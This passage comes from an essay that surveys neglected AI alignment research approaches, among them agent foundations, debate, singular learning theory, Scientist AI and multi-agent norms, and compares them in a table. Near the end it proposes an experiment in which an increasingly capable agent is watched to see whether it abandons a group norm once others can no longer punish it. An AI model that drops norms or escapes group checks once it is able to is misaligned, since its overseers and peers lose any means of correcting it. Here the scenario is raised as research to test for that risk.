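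But a machine checks only that a theorem follows from its assumptions. In debate, one of the methods Resolution studies, two AIs argue in front of a judge. Theorists can prove that honest arguments win if both sides play perfectly, but Resolution's founders point out that this proof is useless if training never produces such players. Fixing this requires finding the right definition of the players that training does produce, and the founders suggest that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics.

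Wentworth and Lorell's theorem supports them. Once the two conditions are stated, the exact version takes only a few lines to prove, so the achievement was seeing that these were the conditions to study. Yudkowsky used to say that stating a problem precisely was 50% or even 80% of solving it. If he was right, an AI that made the rest instantaneous would speed up the work by at most a factor of 2 at 50%, or 1.25 at 80%.

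Those figures assume that AI gives no help with definitions, which is probably too pessimistic. When proofs are quick to produce, a researcher can try a hundred definitions in the time one used to take and discard those with absurd consequences. AI can also be inventive. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz said that the AI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture contains a completely new construction. But the conjecture specified exactly what that construction had to achieve, while there is no agreement on what a theory of aligned minds should prove.

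Some theorists who now have access to these tools are cautious about them. Jeremy Gillen works with four other researchers, several of them formerly at MIRI, on a new agent foundations team at Resolution. He writes in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that he is unsure how much AI will speed up their work but thinks it is worth trying. He also thinks the research is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and he considers delaying superintelligence a higher priority. AI mathematics has made theory easier to pursue, but it has probably also shortened the time left for that theory to become useful.

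### Which approaches are neglected

The fourth of the four tests requires later evidence, which none of these approaches has yet. The other three give mixed results.

| Approach | Available and workable now? | Set aside because of a shared assumption? | Less work as a result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical theories of agency | Yes, on small problems | Partly; MIRI's failure is also a reason | Yes, until 2026 |
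| Proofs for whole systems | Yes for software, no for harm in the world | Mostly no; proofs were too expensive | Yes, on specifying harm |
| Singular learning theory | Yes | Little sign of it | Probably not |
| Scientist AI | Only in simple versions | Partly; profit is also a reason | Yes |
| Rules for living together | Yes | Yes | Probably |

Mathematical theories of agency had a strong claim to being neglected until recently. Many people gave up on them when MIRI did, although one institute's failure is little evidence against approaches it never tried. Funding has begun to return. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, described Resolution, which launched under the name Sequent, as a home for under-resourced research bets. Its founders later announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. According to Resolution, $52 million of that depends on hiring and on how much computing it needs.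 The full grant is more than forty times what the same funder, then called Open Philanthropy, gave MIRI in 2017. The approach remains small, however, because the money will support many kinds of theory and experiment, and only five people have joined the agent foundations team so far.

The same grant weakens the case for singular learning theory, which is part of Resolution's core programme. The theory's difficulty explains its earlier obscurity at least as well as any prejudice does. Researchers neglected proofs for whole systems mainly because of their cost. That was a good reason, but it is disappearing for software. Hardly anyone has worked on how to specify harm, but it isn't clear that anyone knows how to begin.

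Scientist AI is harder to judge. The basic idea dates back at least to Karnofsky's 2012 criticism, and the field has spent far more effort on making agents safe than on doing without them. But a company that builds agents because customers pay for them isn't relying on an untested belief about alignment. Researchers who worked on agent safety were responding sensibly to what companies were going to build.

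Rules for living together therefore have the strongest claim to being neglected, followed by mathematical theories of agency. Alignment researchers ran few experiments on groups of agents, even though such experiments are cheap. The most likely reason is their habit of picturing a single AI with a single goal, which also delayed work on personas. Economists and lawyers have studied human rules for centuries, but few have asked what would hold a society together if some members were much more capable than the rest.

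Both approaches also have an obvious next experiment. To test natural latents, researchers could train several networks separately on the same data and check whether concepts that matter for safety, such as deception, come close to meeting the two conditions. If simple physical concepts came close but the safety concepts did not, the theory would be of little use for alignment. To test the approach based on rules, researchers could let a group of agents learn to enforce a norm, then make one member steadily more capable until the others could no longer punish it. If that agent dropped the norm as soon as it could do so safely, the result would confirm the hunters' example on a small scale.
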